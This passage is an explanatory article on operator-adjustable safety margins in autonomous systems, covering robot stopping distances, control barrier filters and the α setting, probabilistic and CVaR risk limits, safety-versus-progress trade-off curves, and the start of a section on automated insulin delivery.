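# Operator-adjustable safety margins in autonomous systems with a human in the loop

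## What is an operator-adjustable safety margin?

An operator-adjustable safety margin is a buffer that an autonomous system keeps between its current state and harm, and that its operator can make larger or smaller. The buffer can be a distance, a length of time or a probability. For example, a ground robot inspects a building while a supervisor monitors it on a tablet. The robot stops 2 metres from anything it detects as an obstacle. This works well in an open hall, but at a doorway both sides of the frame are closer than 2 metres, so the robot halts until the supervisor reduces the distance.

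A robot half a metre wide that keeps 2 metres clear on either side needs an opening of 4.5 metres. Commercial robots keep much smaller margins, but they also have trouble with narrow openings. Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, is 500 mm wide according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot spec sheet* (2020). By default it tries to stay about 7.5 cm from nearby obstacles, and the person driving it can add a cushion of up to 50 cm, according to the company's *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*. Spot therefore needs a gap of roughly 65 cm by default and 1.65 m with the full cushion, and the company warns that the cushion may prevent it from going through doorways. In *How to change obstacle avoidance Cushion Distance function in Inrobot?*, a post on a software firm's user forum, Ishikawa (2023) described a factory where an application held Spot's cushion at its minimum and the robot sometimes came extremely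 close to people. Ishikawa wanted to be able to adjust the cushion again.

The supervisor in the doorway case is the operator, the person who supervises the system or shares control of it while it works. Pilots, drivers, patients with insulin pumps and users of software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) are also operators. The 2 metres are the safety margin. A setting is a value or named mode that the operator can choose to change the margin. In an automatic intervention, the system overrides, alters, halts or blocks what the operator or the task software was doing, to prevent harm. The robot does this when it halts although the supervisor has told it to go on.

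### Two kinds of error

If the robot would have passed through the door cleanly, its halt there is a nuisance intervention, meaning that no harm would have followed without it. A warning given when no harm was coming is usually called a false alarm. A missed hazard is a case in which harm was coming and the system did not act or warn in time.

*ArtPlanner* (2023), a paper on route planning for legged robots, describes a robot that explored a mock subway station by itself during a competition. A safety threshold kept the robot back from the platform edge; without it, the planner would have placed the robot's final position dangerously close. The developers conclude that the threshold most likely prevented a severe fall, but they infer this from the two planned paths, since nobody ran the robot without the threshold. *Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned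 Aerial Vehicle* (2019) describes a controller that scales down a drone pilot's commands as collision risk rises. Its designers acknowledge that the controller could keep the pilot out of free space that the sensors wrongly register as occupied, and that the pilot may need a way to override it.

Whether harm "would have followed" depends partly on the operator, because an alert pilot can recover from a dive that would kill an unconscious one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on mechanisms that correct unsafe commands, reports that under the criterion behind the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, a recovery is not a nuisance if it comes after an aware pilot would already have pulled up.

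With the same sensing, a system that misses fewer hazards usually makes more needless stops, and vice versa. This happens because the system acts on an estimate of danger, and the estimates for dangerous and harmless situations overlap. As an invented example, suppose a robot approaches obstacles 100 times, 10 of which would end in a collision, and gives each approach a risk score between 0 and 1. A glass door in poor light might score 0.4 and a harmless curtain 0.7. If the robot stops at every score above 0.3, it might avoid 9 of the 10 collisions and stop needlessly 25 times. Raising the threshold to 0.6 might reduce the needless stops to 5 but increase the missed hazards from 1 to 4. Better sensors, a better model of the surroundings or more time to look can reduce both errors by shrinking the overlap, which moving the threshold cannot do.

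Which error a system should tolerate more depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift. A lift door must almost never fail to detect a person in its way, but false alarms matter little because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. In the fighter, an unnecessary recovery interrupts the mission, so the designers accepted very few.

### In, on and out of the loop

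The "loop" is the cycle in which a system observes its surroundings, decides and acts. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) sorts systems by the human's role in this loop. With a human in the loop, the system takes each action only after the person approves it, which suits discrete decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while the person receives status reports and gives guidance. This suits work that is too fast for case-by-case approval or does not need it. With the human out of the loop, the system runs alone, sometimes after initial guidance, for instance where regular communication is impossible.

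People use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to separate traditions: in aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses also serve as training material. In the stricter causal taxonomy of Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a person is on the loop if the process would produce its output without them but they can prevent, modify or override it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same taxonomy and defines a person as in the loop if the process yields no output without them. This test helps classify approval buttons, whatever they are called. If the robot waits at the door until the supervisor responds, the supervisor is in the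 loop. If it drives on after ten seconds without a response, the supervisor is on the loop.

In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners agreed that a human in the loop is today's default. Many expected a shift, as confidence grows, to humans on the loop, who no longer approve each action. One exception was a defence surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. If this shift happens elsewhere, safety margins will matter more, because people will rely on them to stop bad actions.

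Having an operator on the loop appears to help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions with ground robots. Nearly all the higher-risk safety events happened in runs where the robots worked alone, and the researchers attributed this to the operators' inability to step in. The evidence comes partly from what operators said afterwards, and one blamed a collision on a difficult spot rather than on who was in control.

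Adjustable margins are used in systems with a human in or on the loop, and in shared control. In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task through the same input. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) gives the example of a car's steering wheel. The driver and a motor both turn the wheel, and the car follows the sum of their inputs. A system with nobody in or on the loop may still have a margin chosen beforehand, but it has no operator to adjust that margin during operation.

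### What a setting can change

The most familiar settings change a distance or a time. Drivers meet one in adaptive cruise control, where they choose how long a gap the car leaves behind the vehicle ahead. Designers usually build such a distance from physical quantities. For a household robot that follows sketched instructions, *AnyUser* (2026) uses the formula

$$d_{\text{stop}} \approx \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t + \delta$$

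where *v* is the robot's speed (0.30 m/s), *a* its braking (0.60 m/s²), *t* the delay before it reacts (0.10 s) and *δ* an allowance for sensor error (0.10 m). The paper puts the result at about 0.25 m, although the stated values add up to roughly 0.21 m, and the designers then keep 0.30 m to cover differences between robots and floors. About half of the calculated distance is sensor error.

The faster a robot is moving, the more distance each further increase in speed requires, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains mathematical proofs of how far a robot must stay from obstacles. In one configuration, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.05 s, a robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 0.61 m. With brakes twice as strong, it needs 0.33 m. The formula also gives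 a speed limit for a given distance. With the original brakes, the robot may drive at 1.48 m/s where the nearest wall is 1.25 m away, and at 0.61 m/s through a door whose frame is 0.25 m away. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, the limit at the door drops to 0.12 m/s. A robot can therefore often get through a doorway by slowing down, without losing its protection. A fixed margin of 2 metres at every speed rules that out and leaves the supervisor to compensate.

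A setting can also fix the accepted probability of harm. *RADIUS* (2023) demonstrates this on a one-tenth-scale car that plans its path to keep the risk of collision below a chosen limit. At low limits, the car would not change lanes to overtake another vehicle whose position was uncertain; at higher limits, it overtook aggressively. When the other vehicle moved sideways into its path, the car with the low limit braked and never reached its destination, while the car with the higher limit swerved into the next lane and got there. The demonstrations show that the limit changes the car's behaviour, but they do not measure how often it would crash at each limit.

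A strict limit can leave a robot stuck. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) shows a robot with a fixed risk level approaching an obstacle until no permitted move remains. The designers instead use an adaptive margin, which the system changes by itself. The robot starts cautiously, turns early and then relaxes the margin as needed. Relaxing the margin without another safeguard could lead to collisions, so the designers also add a buffer zone around the robot's path.

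Other settings move a decision threshold, the value of a risk estimate above which the system warns, stops or asks for input. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight* (Herrmann, 2026) describes software that recommends replacing an industrial pump when its pressure fluctuates too much. A plant operator who thinks the warnings are premature can raise the tolerated fluctuation. Before relying on the new threshold, she can test it against past pump failures and count how many it would have missed.

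Finally, some settings are presets, which let the operator choose a style of behaviour from a few named modes. A driver who picks a calm profile, for example, may change the following gap, the acceleration and how readily the car changes lanes all at once. The permission modes of software agents are also presets. A preset lets the operator avoid setting the individual values, but it also hides them.

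The kinds of margin can overlap. The guarantee in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance* assumes a maximum obstacle speed. If an engineer chooses a speed that most obstacles stay below, rather than one that none can exceed, the guarantee becomes a probability of safety. A margin in metres may therefore include an accepted risk that nobody has told the operator about.

### Caution, autonomy and the off switch

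How cautious a system is, how much it does by itself and whether its protection is switched on are separate choices, though people often confuse them. Herrmann's example of a self-parking car shows the difference. The driver can pause the parking if small children approach, or take the wheel and park the car herself if it is about to roll onto the watered ground around a tree. She changes the safety margin only if she instead leaves the car in charge and tells it, for this one manoeuvre, to reverse direction further from the tree.

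Roboticists call the amount a machine does by itself its level of autonomy. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), the levels run from pure teleoperation, where the human controls everything, to full autonomy, and either the operator alone or both the operator and the robot's software can switch between them. The level of autonomy is easy to confuse with the safety margin because changing the level can also change how the robot is protected. On the robot in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), assisted teleoperation only slows the machine near obstacles, whereas autonomous navigation steers around them where it can. Participants who switched to teleoperation for fine positioning therefore also changed the kind of collision avoidance they had.

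Switching a protection off is cruder than reducing its margin. In a Spot user guide reproduced on ManualsHive, Boston Dynamics suggests turning obstacle avoidance off to walk the robot through curtains or tall grass, and cautions that it will then hit any obstacle the operator does not avoid. The F-16 system has two modes, one with larger buffers and one with smaller, and a separate off switch. Hobbs and Li list the ability to modify risk parameters among the design principles that contribute to safety, because what counts as a nuisance varies by mission. Also, an operator who cannot reduce a margin that blocks the work can only switch the protection off, which removes it for real hazards too.

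Two questions recur throughout the subject. The first is how much useful work a safety margin prevents. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance* points out that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe but useless, so the safety benefit of every margin has to justify the work lost. The second is how well the operator can predict when the system will intervene and what it will do. One of the search-and-rescue operators asked for a display of the areas that might be dangerous for the robot. A supervisor who has just cut the safety distance from 2 metres to 10 centimetres to get through a doorway needs similar information about the corridor behind it.

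## How does changing the setting change what the machine does?

When the supervisor at the doorway cuts the safety distance from 2 metres to 10 centimetres, she changes one number in a safety filter, a program that checks each movement command before it reaches the motors. The filter uses a model of how the robot moves to predict the effect of the command. If the robot can still stay out of danger afterwards, the command passes. Otherwise, the filter changes the command. The check is the same whether the command comes from a joystick, route-planning software or a neural network, so engineers can replace the planning software without repeating the safety proof, which Hobbs and colleagues list among the method's advantages.

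A filter contains several numbers that an operator could adjust. Some move the line that the robot may not cross, while others only change how it slows down as it approaches that line. A control panel could label either kind "caution", even though their effects differ.

### Which states are safe

The model describes the robot at each moment by its state *x*, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. A margin function *g(x)* turns this list into a single number that measures the distance from harm. For a robot driving towards a wall, *g* can be the distance left before a forbidden zone in front of the wall. For a simulated racing car, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) uses the smaller of the distances to the edge of the track and to the nearest opponent. The failure set contains all the states where *g* is negative, which means that the robot has already entered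 the zone, or that the car has already left the track or hit an opponent.

A positive *g* does not make a state safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. The filter therefore needs to know the states from which the machine can still avoid failure forever, and engineers call the largest such collection the maximal safe set. They find it by giving every state a safety value *V*:

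$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

Here *u* is an action, and *f(x,u)* is the state the model predicts one step after that action. *V* is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If *V* is zero or more, the state belongs to the maximal safe set.

Suppose a robot drives down a narrow corridor at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² at most, so it needs 2 metres to stop. When it is 3 metres from the forbidden zone, *g* is 3 metres but *V* is only 1 metre. When it is 1.5 metres away, *g* is still positive, but *V* is −0.5 metres, and the robot will enter the zone however hard it brakes. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the maximal safe set for a simulated car on a race track and similarly found that the faster the car goes, the further the boundary of the set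 is from the edge of the track.

Computers can calculate *V* on a grid only for machines with up to about six state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. For more complicated machines, engineers train a neural network to approximate *V*. Oh et al. trained theirs for more than three weeks on observations of 133 numbers each.

At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and looks up that state's safety value, *V*. If the value is zero or more, the filter can allow the action. If it is negative, the filter must find another action, and the definition of *V* guarantees that a safe one exists if the current state is safe. The next state is then also safe, so a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it, provided the model is right.

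### The last-resort rule and the smooth rule

The simplest filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over fully:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{op}} & \text{if } V(x_{\text{next}})\ge 0\\[2pt] u_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last-resort filter follows the operator's command, *u*<sub>op</sub>, as long as the model predicts that the machine could still recover from the resulting state, *x*<sub>next</sub>. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback, *u*<sub>safe</sub>, which is the action with the highest safety value. The takeover is abrupt because the fallback doesn't account for what the operator was trying to do. Wang and colleagues add that if the operator keeps steering towards the boundary, control can switch repeatedly, jerking the machine back and forth.

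A smooth filter starts earlier and changes the command as little as it can. It relies on a control barrier function *h*, which is positive inside a set of safe states and zero at the boundary. At each step the filter chooses the action closest to the operator's command that obeys a limit on how fast *h* may fall:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{op}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{\text{next}})-h(x_{\text{now}})\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x_{\text{now}})$$

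The setting *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining reserve that the machine may use in one step. With *α* = 0.1, at least 90% of the reserve is left after one step and at least 81% after two. In general, at least (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup> of it is left after *n* steps. This fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so *h* stays positive.

*h* is a barrier function only if the machine has an allowed action in every state of the set. Designers often construct *h* by hand for a set smaller than the maximal one, because a valid *h* is easier to find there. Oh and colleagues prove that the safety value *V* is itself a valid barrier function, so they can run both rules on the same *V* and compare only how the rules intervene.

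When *α* = 1, the machine may use up its whole reserve in one step. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes such a filter. Like the last-resort filter, it intervenes only at the safety boundary, but it picks the safe action closest to the intended one. A car drifting towards the edge of a track would get only enough steering to keep it on the asphalt, whereas the last-resort filter's fallback might brake hard and turn towards the centre.

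### A robot drives at a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s, the filter checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the operator keeps holding the joystick. Let *h* be the remaining distance in metres to the forbidden zone. At full speed the robot covers 0.2 metres per step, while the rule allows *αh* metres. The filter therefore starts to slow the robot when *αh* = 0.2, or *h* = 0.2/*α*. From there, the permitted speed falls in proportion to *h*.

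| Setting | Filter starts to act at | Time from 10 m to 1 m | Speed at 1 m | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | never | 4.5 s | 2 m/s | none |
| *α* = 1 | 0.2 m | 4.5 s | 2 m/s | 20 m/s² |
| *α* = 0.1 | 2 m | 4.7 s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s² |
| *α* = 0.02 | 10 m | 11.4 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s² |

With *α* = 0.1, the robot covers the first 8 metres at full speed in 4 seconds and the ninth in about 0.7 seconds. With *α* = 0.02, it covers 2% of the remaining distance at each step from the start, so it takes 114 steps, or 11.4 seconds, to reach the same point, where a tenth of the distance is left. The lower setting therefore adds 6.7 seconds, more than doubling the travel time. In the model, the robot stays out of the forbidden zone at either setting, so the lower one adds no protection against crossing the line. It does make the robot brake more gently and move more slowly near the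 wall, which may matter to a passenger or someone standing nearby.

In effect, the operator is choosing a minimum time gap, as a driver does with adaptive cruise control. If the robot may cover at most *αh* in each 0.1-second step, then at its current speed it is always at least 0.1/*α* seconds away from the zone. The gap is 1 second for *α* = 0.1 and 5 seconds for *α* = 0.02.

The time gap is a better number to show an operator than *α*, because the meaning of *α* depends on how often the filter runs. If an engineer shortens the controller's time step to 0.05 seconds and leaves *α* at 0.02, the filter starts to act 5 metres from the wall instead of 10.

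### What limited brakes add

The table assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, but real brakes have limits. The last column shows how much braking each setting requires. Suppose the brakes deliver at most 1 m/s². With *α* = 0.02 the robot never needs more than 0.4 m/s², so the limit has no effect. With *α* = 0.1 the filter lets the robot drive at full speed until 2 metres remain, and one step later only 1.8 metres remain. The robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it ends up about 20 centimetres inside the forbidden zone. These brakes can follow the rule only for *α* up to 0.05, at which the slowdown begins at 4 metres.

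The fault lies in using plain distance as *h*, which ignores the time a moving robot needs to stop. A designer can fix it by subtracting the braking distance:

$$h = d-\frac{v^{2}}{2a}$$

where *d* is the distance to the zone, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest available braking. Under full braking, *d* and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so *h* stays constant. The robot then always has an action that satisfies the rule, and *α* can take any value in its range without a crossing. The setting works as an adjustment of comfort and timing only after somebody has built the limits of the brakes into *h*.

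Wang and colleagues tested a barrier, built by a common method, that ignores the limits on a simulated car's acceleration and turning. It classed unsafe states as safe at a rate of 26%, which they attribute to ignoring those limits. When this barrier supervised the car, 32 of 100 runs ended in a collision. They attribute the collisions instead to the barrier covering only the edge of the track and not the permitted range of speeds and turning rates.

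### Two kinds of caution

If the supervisor widens the forbidden zone by half a metre, the robot has to stop half a metre earlier, and the whole slowdown shifts back by that distance without changing shape. If she lowers *α* instead, the robot starts to slow earlier and brakes more gently, but it may still move right up to the edge of the original zone.

An operator who confuses the size of the zone with *α* may adjust the wrong setting. At the doorway, a zone of 2 metres around each side of the frame covers the whole opening, so no value of *α* gets the robot through, and a higher value only makes it stop sooner. Someone annoyed by a robot that crawls towards every wall might instead shrink the zone from 2 metres to 10 centimetres, giving up most of the clearance. But with *α* = 0.02, the robot would still begin to slow 10 metres before the new boundary, so it would be almost as slow as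 before.

Engineers of ground-collision avoidance for aircraft treat the size of the safety buffer and the timing of the recovery separately. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) fix a buffer above the terrain for a simulated F-16, then tune the barrier function so that the aircraft only just reaches the buffer. They count a recovery as nuisance-free only if its lowest point is at the edge of the buffer and at least one control is at its limit until then. An early, gentle recovery fails this test because a pilot who could have pulled up harder and later would see it as unnecessary. The tuning changes automatically with pitch angle, bank angle and airspeed, so the margin in time adapts while the buffer in metres stays fixed.

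A racing driver may prefer the opposite. Oh and colleagues, who also tested both rules on human drivers, had a computer driver race for ten minutes at each of ten values of their setting *γ*, which equals 1 − *α*. As *α* fell, the control inputs and the car's motion became smoother, but the filter altered the driver's commands more. They chose *α* = 0.3, which they had preferred in a preliminary trial among themselves. It also did well on a score that gave equal weight to three measures, two of smoothness and one of how little the filter altered the driver's input. With different weights, another value could have scored better. Their simulator also runs in steps of only a thirtieth of a second, so *α* = 0.3 is a much bolder setting there than in the wall example.

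Wang and colleagues varied both kinds of setting on a simulated small racing car, with 100 runs each, and counted how many gates along the track the car passed in the runs without a collision. Their *α* is a rate per second, so values of 1 and 2 correspond to using up about 10% and 18% of the reserve in a 0.1-second step.

| Setting | Runs without a collision | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 1 | 100% | 120.8 |
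| *α* = 2 | 98% | 125.5 |
| *α* = 2 with a small extra buffer | 100% | 124.9 |

Two collisions in 100 runs are too few to prove that *α* = 2 is more dangerous, but the theory gives a reason to expect it. The filter worked with a simplified car, and a second controller made the fully simulated car follow the simplified car's path. This is safe only if the simplified car approaches the boundary no faster than the fully simulated car can follow. The small buffer absorbed the tracking error and reduced the gate count by 0.6, while the lower *α* reduced it by 4.7. When the problem is position error, adding a little distance can reduce performance less than slowing the approach everywhere.

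Some filters have a further setting that limits where they act. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) applies the barrier condition only within a band near the boundary, where *h* is at most *δ*, and leaves the operator's command unchanged outside it. The method phases the condition in smoothly, because switching it on all at once at the edge of the band would make the intervention abrupt again. With *δ* = 3 metres and *α* = 0.02, for example, a robot arriving at 2 m/s would suddenly face a limit of 0.6 m/s.

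How much a filter interferes also depends on the set of states it accepts as safe. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a larger set can make a filter less conservative, but the frequency of interventions also depends on the barrier's parameters and the filter's design. In racing simulations by Wang and colleagues, for example, one learned barrier rejected 37% of safe states, yet the car passed about 90 gates with it and 80 with the nearly exact maximal safe set. Both filters used the same *α*, and the car completed every run safely with both.

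### Accepting a probability of harm

The filter described so far uses the robot's exact position. A real robot estimates its position from sensors, and the error has no firm upper limit. Designers can handle this with a chance constraint, which requires the probability of harm to stay below a chosen limit *p*. The accepted risk in *RADIUS*, which changed how the small car overtook, is such a limit.

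Suppose that the error in the robot's distance from a wall follows a normal distribution, centred on zero, with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.2 metres. If the robot stops where it believes itself to be *b* metres from the wall, it touches the wall whenever the error exceeds *b*. To keep the probability of contact at *p*, it needs a buffer of

$$b=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *p*) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability *p*. A limit of 5% requires about 0.33 metres, 1% requires 0.47 and 0.1% requires 0.62. The operator moves a slider marked in percent, and the robot's forbidden zone grows or shrinks in metres. Cutting the risk by a factor of fifty does not even double the buffer.

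These figures apply to a single moment, and a mission contains many. Imagine that the robot drives alongside the wall for a minute, always at the 0.62-metre buffer that belongs to 0.1%. A minute has 600 steps of 0.1 seconds. If each step brings a fresh, independent error, the probability of at least one contact is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{600}\approx 45\%$$

If the robot's map is instead off by the same amount at every step, the probability for the whole minute remains 0.1%. Errors that drift slowly usually give a probability in between. An operator who reads "risk: 0.1%" on a display may therefore be accepting a negligible risk or one close to 50%, depending on what the percentage refers to and how the errors behave.

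A designer can guarantee a risk limit for the whole mission by dividing it among the steps. For a 1% limit over the minute, each of the 600 steps gets 0.0017%, which requires a buffer of 0.83 metres. This method works however the errors are related, because the probability that something goes wrong at least once cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. When the errors are closely related, the buffer is larger than necessary. With normally distributed errors, the buffer grows slowly as the mission gets longer, reaching 0.93 metres for a ten-minute mission.

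### The average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits how often a robot enters a forbidden zone, but not how far it goes in. For example, a robot might drive two routes 100 times each and stop 10 centimetres short of the zone in 99 of the runs on each route. In the remaining run, it might enter the zone by 5 centimetres on the first route and by 2 metres on the second. Both routes meet a 1% limit, although few people would consider them equally safe.

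Conditional value at risk, usually shortened to CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging the worst outcomes. Let *L* be the overshoot, which is negative when the robot stops short, and let *ε* be the fraction of worst cases that count. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(L)=\min_{z}\left\{\,z+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-z,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best *z* is the overshoot that only the worst fraction *ε* of outcomes exceeds, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it. With *ε* = 5%, the measure is the mean overshoot of the worst five runs out of 100. It is −7 centimetres on the first route, so the worst runs still stop short on average. It is +32 centimetres on the second route, which therefore fails a rule that requires a value of zero or less.

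The CVaR rule is stricter than a chance constraint at the same percentage. If the robot stops short on average in the worst 5% of cases, it cannot overshoot in more than 5% of all cases. For a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, switching from the chance constraint to the CVaR rule increases the buffer from 0.33 to 0.41 metres at 5%, from 0.47 to 0.53 at 1% and from 0.62 to 0.67 at 0.1%. The differences are small because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. The two buffers would differ much more for a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by several metres.

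The drawback is that the designer has to know the rare cases well, since the result depends on their size as well as their number. The setting is also harder to explain. Most operators understand "at most one run in a hundred," but the average of the worst hundredth takes some thought.

### Which settings keep the guarantee

If the barrier function is valid, *α* can take any value in its range without affecting the guarantee. Oh and colleagues prove this for 0 ≤ *γ* < 1 if the machine starts in a safe state. A designer can let an operator adjust this setting with fairly little worry, because the worst she can do in the model is make the ride slow or jerky.

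The filter also gives a guarantee at every size of the forbidden zone, but what it guarantees depends on the size. With a zone of 2 metres, it guarantees 2 metres of clearance. With a zone of zero, it guarantees only that the modelled robot does not pass through the wall's surface, so any error in position can cause a collision.

Enlarging the zone during operation can also put the robot in the failure set, where the proof no longer applies. This happens, for example, if the robot is 1 metre from a wall when the supervisor raises the distance to 2 metres. If the designer extends the smooth rule to negative values of *h*, the robot must then back away, at 1 m/s when *α* = 0.1. This may surprise the supervisor and anyone standing behind the robot.

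Other settings are safe over only part of their range. Designers often combine several limits into one barrier by always taking the smallest. This creates sharp corners, which they round off with a smoothing parameter. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Alan and De Schutter, 2025) derives a lower bound for this parameter when the safe set is bounded. Above the bound, the filter always has an allowed action. A sensible interface would not let anyone choose a value below it. The band *δ* has a similar limit in the corridor example if *h* is plain distance, because a filter that activates at 1 metre is no useful help to a robot that needs 2 metres to stop.

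Accepting any probability of harm above zero gives up the absolute guarantee. The setting then limits only how often harm should occur, and that limit is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of errors. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres instead of the assumed 0.2, the buffer for 5% leads to contact in about 14% of cases, the buffer for 1% in 6% and the buffer for 0.1% in 2%. The strictest setting still causes the fewest contacts, but it exceeds its stated limit by the largest factor, about twenty.

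The other settings depend on the model as well. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. Wang and colleagues list noisy measurements, outside disturbances, and delays in sensing and control among the causes of such deviations. They also warn about violations that occur between checks. At 2 m/s and ten checks per second, the robot moves 20 centimetres between checks, so a forbidden strip 10 centimetres wide could lie entirely between two positions that both pass.

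A small error in the model can make a lower *α*, normally the more cautious setting, less safe. Suppose that the floor slopes towards the forbidden zone and the robot slides forward 5 millimetres per step more than its model predicts, while the operator keeps pushing forward. The robot drifts across the line until the smooth rule, extended to negative values of *h*, pushes it back as fast as it slides. It stops 5 centimetres inside the zone with *α* = 0.1, but 25 centimetres inside with *α* = 0.02, because a low *α* also weakens the correction. The lower value was safer when the brakes were limited, so an operator cannot assume that moving *α* in one direction always protects her against errors in the model.

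Designers can allow for such errors by building a worst case into the barrier. In the sloping corridor, requiring an extra 5 millimetres of reserve at each step would keep the robot out of the zone at either setting. This works if the designer knows an upper limit for the disturbance, but it makes the filter more restrictive on level floors.

Learned barriers introduce additional error from the neural network. Wang and colleagues tested theirs afterwards by simulating 2 seconds of driving from each of a million starting states. The test supports, with very high confidence, the claim that at most 1% of the states in the certified set are unsafe over those 2 seconds. This claim applies only if the real conditions match the simulated ones.

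Oh and colleagues found that their network alone was not reliable enough when the filter searched all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's command. Failures fell to nearly zero when they restricted the search to 2,000 candidates on the line between the driver's command and the learned fallback. Altunkaya and Özkol, who derived their barrier from equations rather than training, report that their system prevented a ground collision in all but one of 850 simulated dives.

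## How much task progress does extra caution cost?

In the wall example, a lower *α* more than doubled the robot's travel time without making it less likely to cross the line. Extra caution usually does make a robot somewhat safer, and the operator has to judge whether the added safety is worth the lost work. To do that, she needs to know how much safety and task progress to expect at each value of *α*.

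The invented robot from the first section stops whenever its risk score exceeds a threshold. Suppose an engineer replays its 100 approaches to obstacles with a threshold of 0.1 as well:

| Threshold | Collisions | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 60 |

Each row is a point on a trade-off curve, the set of the best available pairs of safety and task progress. To trace the curve, the engineer varies one setting across its range and keeps the robot, the task and the other settings the same. The method also works for a software agent that asks permission for actions above some level of risk.

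### Reading the price from the slope

The slope between two points on the curve is the price of caution:

$$\text{price of caution}=\frac{\text{task progress lost}}{\text{harm avoided}}$$

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 20 needless stops and prevents three collisions, or about 7 needless stops per prevented collision. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds 35 more stops and prevents one more collision. The ratio rises because the remaining hazard produces sensor readings close to those of harmless situations, so a threshold low enough to catch it also catches many harmless situations.

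If a needless stop wastes one minute and a collision takes 20 minutes to clear up, 0.3 is the best of these thresholds. If a collision takes an hour, 0.1 is best. When the obstacles include people, lost time is no longer a sufficient measure of a collision's harm, but the slope still shows how much work the supervisor gives up for each accident avoided.

Some settings lie below the curve, meaning another available setting would improve safety without reducing progress, or progress without reducing safety. In the racing simulations by Wang and colleagues, for example, the car avoided every collision at *α* = 1 and also at *α* = 2 with a small extra buffer, but it passed more gates with the latter. Judging by 100 runs, *α* = 1 gave up progress without improving safety. An operator who could adjust only *α* could not have found the better combination, because it also needed the buffer.

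Once a system is on its curve, the setting can only trade safety against progress. To get more of both, engineers have to move the curve. If they halve the position error of the robot beside the wall, from a standard deviation of 0.2 metres to 0.1, the buffer for a 5% risk of contact shrinks from 0.33 metres to 0.16, and the buffer for a 0.1% risk shrinks from 0.62 to 0.31. The supervisor can then halve the buffer at the same risk, or keep the old buffer and have far less risk. Stronger brakes have a similar effect because they shorten the stopping distance. Better prediction helps because the robot no longer has to avoid places that a person or vehicle will not reach.

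### Insulin pumps with an adjustable target

Automated insulin delivery provides unusually good measurements of such a curve, because thousands of people use the same algorithm at different settings while sensors record the results all day. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the years, and too much makes glucose fall too low. Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues (2021) note in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* that long periods of low glucose during sleep can cause seizures, coma and death.

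The system connects a glucose sensor, an algorithm and an insulin pump in a loop. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, the Omnipod 5 algorithm uses the sensor's readings every five minutes to predict glucose for the next hour, then delivers small doses of insulin as needed to keep it at the target. If it predicts low glucose, it reduces or stops the insulin. It cannot remove insulin already in the body, so it can only respond to a predicted low by withholding more. Patients still have to announce meals and take a dose for them, because food can raise glucose faster than the small automatic doses bring it down.

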